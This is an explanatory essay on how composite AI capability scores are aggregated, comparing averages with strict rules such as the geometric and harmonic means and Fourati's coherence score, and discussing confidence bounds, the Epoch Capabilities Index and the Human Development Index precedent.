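# Conservative Aggregation of AI Capability Scores: The Case For and Against Reporting the Lower Number

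## How capability scores are combined, and three ways to make them cautious

A composite score of AI capability combines a system's results on several tests into one number. Research groups publish such scores because long tables of results are hard to compare across systems or years. The formula used to combine the results, called the aggregation rule, can change the score by a factor of two or more. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates AI systems on ten mental abilities and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of those abilities. It averages the ten results and puts GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, at 58% of that level (57% in the paper's current version). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the same ten results under a rule that gives weak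 abilities more influence, and puts GPT-5 at 24%.

### From test questions to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method of marking the answers, that evaluators use to compare AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that benchmarks may be most useful where an organisation is short of time, money or expertise. It also says that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

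Benchmark results come in different units, such as percentages of correct answers, times and prices. Normalisation puts them on a common scale, usually 0 to 100. The OECD's widely used *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists nine methods, two of which matter here. Min-max normalisation scores each system by its position between the worst and the best in the sample. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses it to grade how economically 39 organisations spend on AI. On each measure, the best organisation gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall proportionally in between. A newcomer that beats the current best therefore lowers the scores of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure the distance to a fixed reference, with the well-educated adult set at 100%, so GPT-5's score does not change when a rival improves.

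Putting scores on a common scale does not make equal gains equivalent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a legal test and a quantitative test that are both scored from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.05 on each may represent quite different amounts of improvement, and adding the two gains assumes they are equivalent, which nobody has shown.

The next step is to choose weights, which set how much each test contributes to the total. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produces them, and this applies to equal weights too. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities 10% to reward breadth. But three of the ten are working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval, so memory, broadly defined, accounts for 30% of the total, while mathematics accounts for 10%. Equal weights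 would give a different total if the mind were divided into different abilities.

Weights can also make scores more lenient. Wong and colleagues' main method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each organisation the weights that make its own score as high as possible. Seven of the 39 organisations reached a perfect score, several of them because the method put nearly all the weight on the one measure where they did best.

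### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. The ordinary average is fully compensatory, because ten points gained on mathematics cancel ten points lost on memory, whatever the two scores are. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of indices of national wellbeing, calls the average "fully compensatory" for this reason. It places the minimum at the other extreme. The minimum is the lowest score in the set, so gains on other abilities cannot raise it.

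A single formula, the power mean, covers both extremes and everything between them. For n scores s_1 to s_n with equal weights, it is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. The exponent p sets the compensability. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, because 1/p has no value there, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = -1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

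Take a system that scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests, and compare it with one that scores 70 on all three.

| Exponent p | Rule | 90, 90, 30 | 70, 70, 70 | Gain on one 90 needed to offset a small loss on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | equal to the loss |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 62.4 | 70 | 3 times the loss |
| -1 | Harmonic mean | 54 | 70 | 9 times the loss |
| minus infinity | Minimum | 30 | 70 | no gain is enough |

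The last column uses da Silva Vieira and colleagues' formula for the rate of exchange between two equally weighted scores. The rate is the ratio of the higher score to the lower, here 3, raised to the power 1 - p. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long documents, uses the same three numbers to justify its choice of the harmonic mean. It mistakenly gives the result as 50.6, but 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30) is 54.

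The power mean never falls as p rises. A strict score, here one with p below 1, is therefore never above the average (p = 1), and it equals the average only when all the scores are equal. The geometric mean is the easiest example. Its logarithm is the average of the scores' logarithms, and the logarithm curve flattens as it climbs, so a drop from 70 to 30 lowers that average more than two rises from 70 to 90 raise it. Because the strict score falls below the average only when scores are uneven, a system that scores 30 on everything still gets 30, even though it is weak throughout.

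The United Nations uses the geometric mean for its Human Development Index. According to the OECD handbook, this gives a country more reason to improve its worst areas than a plain average would. Likewise, a developer has more reason to improve a model's one very weak ability. But a single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, then averages the power mean over all exponents from -1 to 1. This average is the coherence score, which is 24% for GPT-5.

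The rule can also change which system ranks first, depending on how much the systems' profiles differ. A system that scores 60 on every test loses to the 90, 90, 30 system under the arithmetic and geometric means, but beats it under the harmonic mean. Among the 26 models that Huang and colleagues tested, replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean barely changed the order. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. Only the minimum made a visible difference, moving one model seven places. However, their composite has just three inputs, each already an average of scores, which probably smooths away much of the unevenness that a strict rule would penalize. The choice of rule may therefore matter little for some leaderboards, but it matters a great deal for claims about distance from human level, because those claims depend on the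 score itself.

Strict rules also magnify the effect of earlier choices about scale. Suppose the 30 comes from a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%. If an evaluator rescales that test so that guessing scores zero, the 30 becomes 6.7. The arithmetic mean then falls from 70 to 62.2, while the harmonic mean falls from 54 to 17.4.

### Three things "conservative" can mean

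A strict rule is one of three ways to make a score cautious, and people discussing AI progress often confuse it with the other two. Under a strict rule, the evaluator accepts each test result without adjusting it and lets poor results lower the total.

An evaluator can also be strict earlier, when deciding what counts as success on a single task. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, completes each of its tasks in 80% of attempts. Under a lenient standard, it earns 80 points. If the evaluator requires three successes in a row, and the attempts are independent, the agent earns about 51 points (0.8 cubed is 0.512). A strict aggregation rule would not lower this agent's score, because the agent is equally unreliable at everything and so has an even profile.

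The measurement itself is also uncertain, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is the range of true values that are plausible given the data, and the lower confidence bound is the bottom of that range. The textbook method starts from the standard error, which for a share of correct answers a on N questions is the square root of a(1 - a)/N. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the lower bound is about 72%.

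Halving this gap takes four times as many questions. The lower bound rises to about 76% with 400 questions and to about 79% with 10,000. The other two deductions do not shrink as questions are added. A system whose true abilities are 90, 90 and 30 still has a harmonic mean of 54, and the agent that succeeds four times in five still succeeds three times in a row only about half the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed that most question-and-answer benchmarks still lacked error bars, and set out how to calculate them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that error bars are needed but object to using the textbook formula on small tests, which are becoming more common as benchmarks turn to expert work that is expensive to write and mark. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks for models whose true accuracy they knew, then counted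 how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails most plainly when a model gets a perfect score. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so the lower bound is 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that pulls the estimate towards the middle of the scale before calculating the range. For 80% on 100 questions, the Wilson lower bound is about 71%, which is hardly a change. For a perfect score on 20 questions, it is about 84%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an intermediate case. When a model finds 88% of the true instances in a sample of 30, the lower bound moves from 76.3% to 71.9%.

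The bound also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are broader because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the benchmark but uncertain across the wider population. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the benchmark tests the wrong thing, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix that problem.

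These forms of caution can be combined. Suppose each of the scores 90, 90 and 30 rests on 100 questions. The lower bound of the arithmetic mean is then about 66, four points below the mean itself. The lower bound of the harmonic mean is about 44, ten points below that mean. The second gap is wider because a one-point error on the 30 shifts the harmonic mean by 1.08 points, while the same error on a 90 shifts it by 0.12, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the weakest test. Huang and colleagues carry each test's uncertainty through to their composite by the same method, and with 6,438 test items in all, they typically get intervals of one or two points. The combined effect matters more on small benchmarks. In the example, 66, 54 and 44 are all "conservative" scores for the same system, but 66 allows for sampling error, 54 gives more weight to the weakest result, and 44 does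 both.

Most of the argument over headline numbers is about the aggregation rule, and there are three main positions. Fourati argues for a strict score because a system with a crippling weakness in one essential ability is not general, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues report the equal-weight average, which counts a point gained on any ability the same. Reynolds argues that the choice should depend on the decision being made. On this view, letting strengths offset weaknesses may be fine for a descriptive index, but it is unacceptable when a single kind of failure, such as a legal citation that nobody can trace, should rule a system out.

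## The case for a strict composite score

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their own average. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia", which the total could obscure. They therefore advise evaluators to publish all ten results alongside the total. Fourati agrees that the total can hide such a weakness, but wants to change the formula so that such a system could not score 90%.

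### The AGI Score and its ten results

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition. Psychologists built it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it.

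Hendrycks and colleagues divide each broad ability's 10 points among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one sample question, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. The framework describes tasks, and graders choose the tests, so they can use the best ones available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals for the same system.

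Their results, as percentages of the adult reference level, are as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
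| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI Score (average) | 27 | 57 |

This is a jagged profile, with very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But under their formula, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 10 would add as much to the total as raising its general knowledge score from 90 to 100. Fourati's proposal is meant to make the formula fit the analogy.

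Both scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the site where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without grades on the ten abilities, nobody can calculate the average or the strict score for 2026 models.

### How the coherence score works

Fourati argues from the definition of AGI, which requires a system to be reasonably good at every ability. A system can have a high average without meeting this condition, which Fourati calls "coherent sufficiency". Fourati also cites research finding that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, and that limits in working memory or mental speed can hold back reasoning and learning. Similarly, in engineering, the weakest component of a complex system can limit the performance of the whole.

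The argument from the definition is the most convincing of these. The correlation between human abilities is weaker support than it seems, because an average and a strict score come out nearly the same when abilities rise and fall together. Experience with human tests therefore gives little guidance on how to score a system that is strong in some abilities and weak in others. Whether a weak ability limits what an AI system can do overall is an empirical question, and workarounds such as external search tools make it harder to answer.

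The coherence score averages the power mean over exponents p from -1 to 1. Fourati used the first version of the AGI Score, which gives GPT-5 an ordinary average (p = 1) of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the ten scores and squares the result, which gives 0.50. At this exponent, the zero for memory storage still does not lower the result much.

At p = 0, the geometric mean, the floor of one millionth that Fourati substitutes for a zero starts to matter. Its tenth root is about 0.25, so memory storage alone cuts the result to a quarter of what it would be with a perfect score there, and the geometric mean is 0.16. (This assumes scores from 0 to 1. With the same floor on a 0-to-100 scale, as in the printed formula, the result would be about 10%.) At p = -1, the harmonic mean, the result is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The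 floor's reciprocal is one million and the other nine add up to about 17, so the result is about 0.00001, which rounds to zero.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

A reader can approximate the last step by hand. If the first and last values are given half weight, GPT-5's five results add up to 95. Dividing by the four intervals between them gives 23.75, close to the published 24.

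Fourati averages over a range of exponents because the strictest ones can reduce an uneven profile's score to almost zero, while the arithmetic mean can hide a complete failure. The range from -1 to 1 is a compromise, and the choices of range and floor are both judgements that affect the result.

The rule does what Fourati wants in the case of amnesia. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero for memory storage averages 90% but has a coherence score of about 38%. A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities gets 90% under both rules. Anyone who thinks these two systems are clearly unequal has a reason to prefer the strict score.

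Most of GPT-5's penalty, though, comes from its 0% score in memory storage. Fourati simulates a successor, labelled "GPT-6?", by raising that score to 30% and leaving the other nine unchanged. The average rises from 58% to 61%, while the coherence score rises from 24% to about 55%. The gap between them shrinks from 34 points to about 6, although the profile is still very uneven.

A strict score can show faster relative progress than an average. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average roughly doubled while the coherence score more than tripled, because GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 has one. In points, however, the average gained more, rising by 31 while the coherence score rose by 17.

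### Finer abilities and other tests

Each of the ten results is an average of narrower ones, so a high score can offset a low one there too. Fourati recalculates each ability as a weighted geometric mean, keeping the original weights. GPT-5 still scores 100% in mathematics and in reading and writing, and its general knowledge falls only from 90% to 87%. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, working memory from 40% to 3%, vision from 40% to 1%, hearing from 60% to 1.4%, and speed from 30% to almost nothing. Even the plain average of the ten recalculated results is about 31%. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

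That conclusion goes too far. In hearing, GPT-5 gets full marks for recognising speech and two thirds of the marks for its voice, but zeros for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement bring its score down to 1.4%. It would be wrong to call a system almost deaf for failing at rhythm when it transcribes speech perfectly. A strict rule assumes that every ability on the list is essential, which is plausible for memory or reasoning but much less so for musical judgement.

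The marking is also coarse. Phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement are worth one point each, and the published results are in whole points, so a system with slight skill may get a zero. This lowers an average by less than a point, but it can reduce a geometric mean by nearly the whole score.

Fourati's other test uses 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, instead of the human model. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, coding, images, video and long documents. Of the four models compared, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest power mean at every exponent, and its coherence score is 67%. Fourati lists the scores for all four models, so readers can also calculate the ordinary average and the harmonic mean.

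| Model | Average | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without MathArena Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 10.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 6.7 | 29.6 |

GPT-5.1 scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average but clearly lower on the stricter harmonic mean, partly because it scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%. The average obscures this difference, which matters to users who want an agent to operate a computer.

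The last column shows that a strict rule can penalise a model for taking a hard test as much as for having a weak ability. Three of the four models scored 1.6% or less on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult contest problems, but between 87% and 94% on AIME 2025, another mathematics contest. Their low Apex scores reflect the difficulty of the problems and hardly show a lack of mathematical ability, yet removing this one benchmark more than doubles their harmonic means. On the AGI Score's fixed scale, a low result means a weakness by human standards. The 17 benchmarks have no such common reference, so a low score on one of them may only mean that the test was hard.

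Fourati also recognises that no percentage can express progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability, and these 17 omit some, including lasting memory. Gemini 3 Pro's 67% is therefore not comparable with GPT-5's 24%. Fourati adds that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability has not achieved a fraction of AGI but has merely developed unevenly. This is sensible, but it means that the 24% is not a fraction of AGI either.

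### The comparison with harder benchmarks

Fourati argues that the lower number is also more accurate because it is closer to results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, GPT-5 scored about 10% at its high setting and GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its average of 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, GPT-4 scored roughly 6%, close to its coherence score of 7% and far from its average of 27%.

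The ARC-AGI-2 score of 18% and the coherence score of 24% are on unrelated scales, so their closeness is no evidence that either measures general intelligence well. The first is the share of a particular set of puzzles that the model solved, and the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles. The second combines ten comparisons of the model with an educated adult.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* leaderboard lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. If coherence scores still matched ARC-AGI-2 scores, these models would score around 95% on coherence too. But a model that scores zero on memory storage cannot get a coherence score above about 38%, however well it does on the other nine abilities. The two scores can therefore still match only if these models have largely overcome the weakness in memory storage that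 lowers GPT-5's score most.

Memory still limits performance in some settings. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning between requests, though the two results used different effort settings. These results are much better evidence for Fourati's view that one weak ability can drag down others than the resemblance between 24% and 18%.

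The comparison with BIG-Bench Extra Hard has a different flaw, because that benchmark's low scores are partly a result of its design. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced every task in an older benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks, on which leading models were scoring above 90%, with a harder one. They kept revising or replacing each new task until two reference models both scored below 70% on it. Their headline figure is also already a strict score, since it is a harmonic mean across the 23 tasks. The best general-purpose model got 9.8% on this measure but answered 23.9% of the questions correctly. Among models specialised in reasoning, the best results were 44.8% and 54.2% respectively.

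Fourati's 6% for GPT-4 is on the strict scale, so the comparison is between two strict scores. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) gives both the harmonic mean and plain accuracy for five other models. Two of them have harmonic means close to GPT-4's, at 5.3% and 5.5%, and they answered 20.2% and 17.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-4's plain accuracy was probably similar, which would make it at least as close to its average of 27% as to its coherence score of 7%.

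Results from the same five models show how a strict score can magnify a problem in the testing itself. Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B had almost the same accuracy, 20.3% and 19.1%, but Llama's harmonic mean was about twice as high, at 8.7% against 4.0%. But the marking program failed to find an answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's responses, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. Some of the difference may therefore come from how GPT-OSS presents its answers, or from responses that ended too early, rather than from weaker reasoning.

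BIG-Bench Extra Hard shows that strict scores are practical. Its designers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a harmonic mean as the headline score and also reported plain accuracy, so readers can see how much the harmonic mean lowers the result.

### Uneven results within a benchmark

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) provides better evidence that averages can mislead. It examines whether a benchmark's overall score represents a model's results on the different topics within that benchmark. For example, a biology test made up mostly of microbiology questions could give a high score to a model that knows little about plants or animals.

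They tested 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the questions into groups according to how similarly the model responded to them, and measured its accuracy in every group. They then calculated a statistic, Harmony, from the share p_i that each group i receives:

p_i is proportional to w_i × exp(-((a_i - μ) / b)²)

Here w_i is the group's share of the questions, a_i the model's accuracy on the group, μ its accuracy on the whole benchmark, and b a measure of the typical spread between groups. Groups with accuracy far from μ get very small shares. Harmony is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high when the groups are similar in size and accuracy, and low when a few dominate.

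Harmony varied widely across the benchmarks, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that those with low Harmony are more likely to produce totals that overstate broad competence. To check this, they removed questions that were too similar to others. They removed 5% to 50% of each benchmark, with the largest cuts where Harmony was lowest. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, it shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount.

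Larger models did not reliably have more even results. Results became less even with size in the Qwen and Llama families but more even in Gemma and OLMo. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, Harmony rose steadily while overall accuracy changed only slightly. The models were becoming more consistent across topics, but their average accuracy showed little of this change.

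This supports part of the case for strict scores by showing that an average can conceal differences a user would care about, and that such differences are common in widely used benchmarks. It does not show that the total should be lower. The pruning test establishes that some totals depend on the mix of questions, but whether those totals are too high depends on which topics are overrepresented. Where overrepresentation is the problem, weighting topics equally would address it without a strict rule.

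Harmony would also make a poor replacement for an average. Because b grows with the spread between groups, doubling all the gaps can leave Harmony unchanged, and an unusual strength can lower it as much as an unusual weakness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose publishing it beside accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise publishing the whole profile, and both proposals leave the headline average unchanged.

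### The Human Development Index as a precedent

The best-known switch from an average to a strict score happened outside AI, in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990 to compare countries on health, education and income. The index was at first the arithmetic mean of three component scores. The *Human Development Report 2010* replaced that with the geometric mean.

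The report's reasons were much like Fourati's. Under the old rule, income could fully offset health, however poor a country's health became. Under the new rule, a bad result on any component directly lowers the total, and a 1% fall in any component score has the same effect. The report also argued that health, education and income are all important in themselves and hard to compare, and that a geometric mean reflects this better than an average. The change lowered index values most in countries with uneven development but had only a moderate effect on the rankings.

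Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that few users would realise what the new formula implied about the value of a longer life. The index scores life expectancy L by its distance above a minimum of 20 years. It scores income per person y by the logarithm of its ratio to a minimum, which in 2010 was $163 a year. Under the geometric mean, the extra annual income that offsets a small fall in life expectancy, per year of life lost, is

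y × ln(y / 163) / (L - 20)

Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 per person and a life expectancy of about 47, and the formula values a year of life there at about 50 cents. In Qatar, where income was about $79,000 and life expectancy was 76, the value is nearly $9,000. An arithmetic mean with the same limits would have valued a year of life at about a tenth of annual income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

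The 50-cent figure arises because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum, which put its income score close to zero. A geometric mean gives enormous weight to small gains near zero. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country's index could still rise after its health system collapsed if its economy grew a little. He argued that a different formula could have limited substitution while largely avoiding these results, without a return to the old average.

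Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the index measures people's capabilities and that Ravallion was wrong to read its trade-offs as the price of a life. On this view, the low figure for Zimbabwe reflects how much an extra dollar can do for people who have almost nothing.

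GPT-5's zero creates a more extreme version of the same difficulty. Suppose a developer raised its memory storage score from 0% to 1% and halved its mathematics score in the process. Its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 37%, although few people would call the result a better system. A defender of strict scores could answer, like Klugman and her co-authors, that the score is a description of a profile and not a recommendation to make any trade. But this is hard to reconcile with the OECD handbook's argument that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to improve their worst results. It can only have that effect if people act on the trade-offs in the formula, which are absurd near zero.

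## The case for averages, and how strict scores can hide progress

An equal-weight average avoids the strange trade-offs near zero, because a point gained on any ability counts the same. People who prefer averages see this as the main advantage. The average rises when any ability improves, and anyone can work out beforehand by how much.

A strict score rises mostly when the weakest abilities improve. Suppose a developer raised nine of GPT-5's abilities to the level of a well-educated adult and left long-term memory storage at zero. The average would rise from 58% to 90%. The geometric mean, with the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for a zero, would rise only from 16% to 25%. Fourati could answer, correctly, that the new system is still not general. But a measure of progress should also distinguish a system that falls short on one ability from one that falls short on eight, as GPT-5 does.

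Averaging also cancels some of the noise in test results if they are all measurements of one underlying ability. In that case, there is no reason to treat the lowest result as the most accurate.

The evidence on whether AI test results behave like this is mixed. Huang and colleagues compared seven kinds of long-document task across 26 models. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. But skill with code was almost unrelated to skill at retrieving facts from a long text (0.07). There seems to be a common ability, but it leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

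### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has built an index on the idea of a common ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so that readers can compare models that never took the same tests. It treats each result as the product of two unknowns, the capability of the model and the difficulty of the benchmark. The index's original formula predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

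score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%.

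Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all its results, which lets it compare models from different years. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the older one, which puts its capability two units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 50% on the newer one, which puts its capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. The newer benchmark is therefore two units harder. Model B took only the older test and scored 50%, while model C took only the newer test and scored 73%. C is therefore three units more capable than B, although they have no test in common.

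The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore cannot determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 165 does not mean 10% more capability than 150. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

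That last property depends on the choice of curve. Another S-shaped curve, with longer or shorter tails, might fit the results about as well, and it would change the distances between the models but hardly change their order. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether progress has sped up.

The index does avoid penalising a model for taking a hard test, which the harmonic mean did with MathArena Apex. The formula predicts low scores on hard benchmarks, so a low score there barely reduces a model's index value. The value falls mainly when the model does worse than others of similar capability.

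Epoch AI's table of readings, which runs to summer 2026, includes the following.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

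The record has since risen to 173 among 242 models, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. That is 23 points above GPT-5, a gain about as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took developers little more than half the time. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and now ranks 44th. Neither the AGI Score nor the coherence score covers these newer models yet.

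Small differences on the index mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but both models' intervals are about six points wide. Earlier scores also change, because each new result alters the joint fit. GPT-5.2 is listed at 155 on its own page and 153.3 in the table of trends. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

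### What a single index leaves out

Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low readings even if they are very capable in their own field. The formula gives each model only one capability value, so a model that is far ahead in mathematics and far behind in everything else gets a value somewhere in between, which describes neither its mathematics nor the rest. In the standard version of this kind of statistical model, which comes from educational testing, the estimate depends only on a weighted total of a system's scores, so strong results offset weak ones much as they do in an average.

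The same thing happens on a smaller scale among the leading general models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That lead came partly from a record 170 in mathematics. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a coding model by the overall index would have picked GPT-6 Astra, even though it scored lower on software engineering.

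Epoch AI deals with this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, all scaled to its general index. A model gets a score in a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks, since results near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability. The general index requires results on at least four benchmarks.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, which makes the index overestimate it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models trail proprietary ones. Developers may also report only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

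Lacking an ability cannot lower a model's reading if no benchmark in the index tests for it, which is a harder problem and a good argument for the strict side. GPT-5's reading is 150 by definition, and nobody could tell from it that the model stores no long-term memories. Nor can an employer tell from a high reading whether a model is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the institute's standard for employees.

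### The number that replaces a zero

Strict scores require choices that an average does not, such as which number to substitute for a zero. Fourati describes one millionth as small enough not to affect the scores. That is true of the ten individual scores, but the choice has a large effect on the composite.

| Number substituted for GPT-5's zero | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| None (a true zero) | 0 | 22 |
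| One billionth | 8 | 23 |
| One millionth (Fourati's choice) | 16 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 29 |
| 1% | 39 | 36 |

Fourati published only the 16 and the 24. The other figures are new calculations, made with a method that reproduces both published values. They use the first version of the AGI Score, which put GPT-5's working memory at 50%. The current version puts it at 40%, which would lower the 16 to 15.

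GPT-5's performance is the same in every row, but the geometric mean in the middle column halves each time the substitute becomes a thousand times smaller. This is because the formula takes a tenth root, and the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2.

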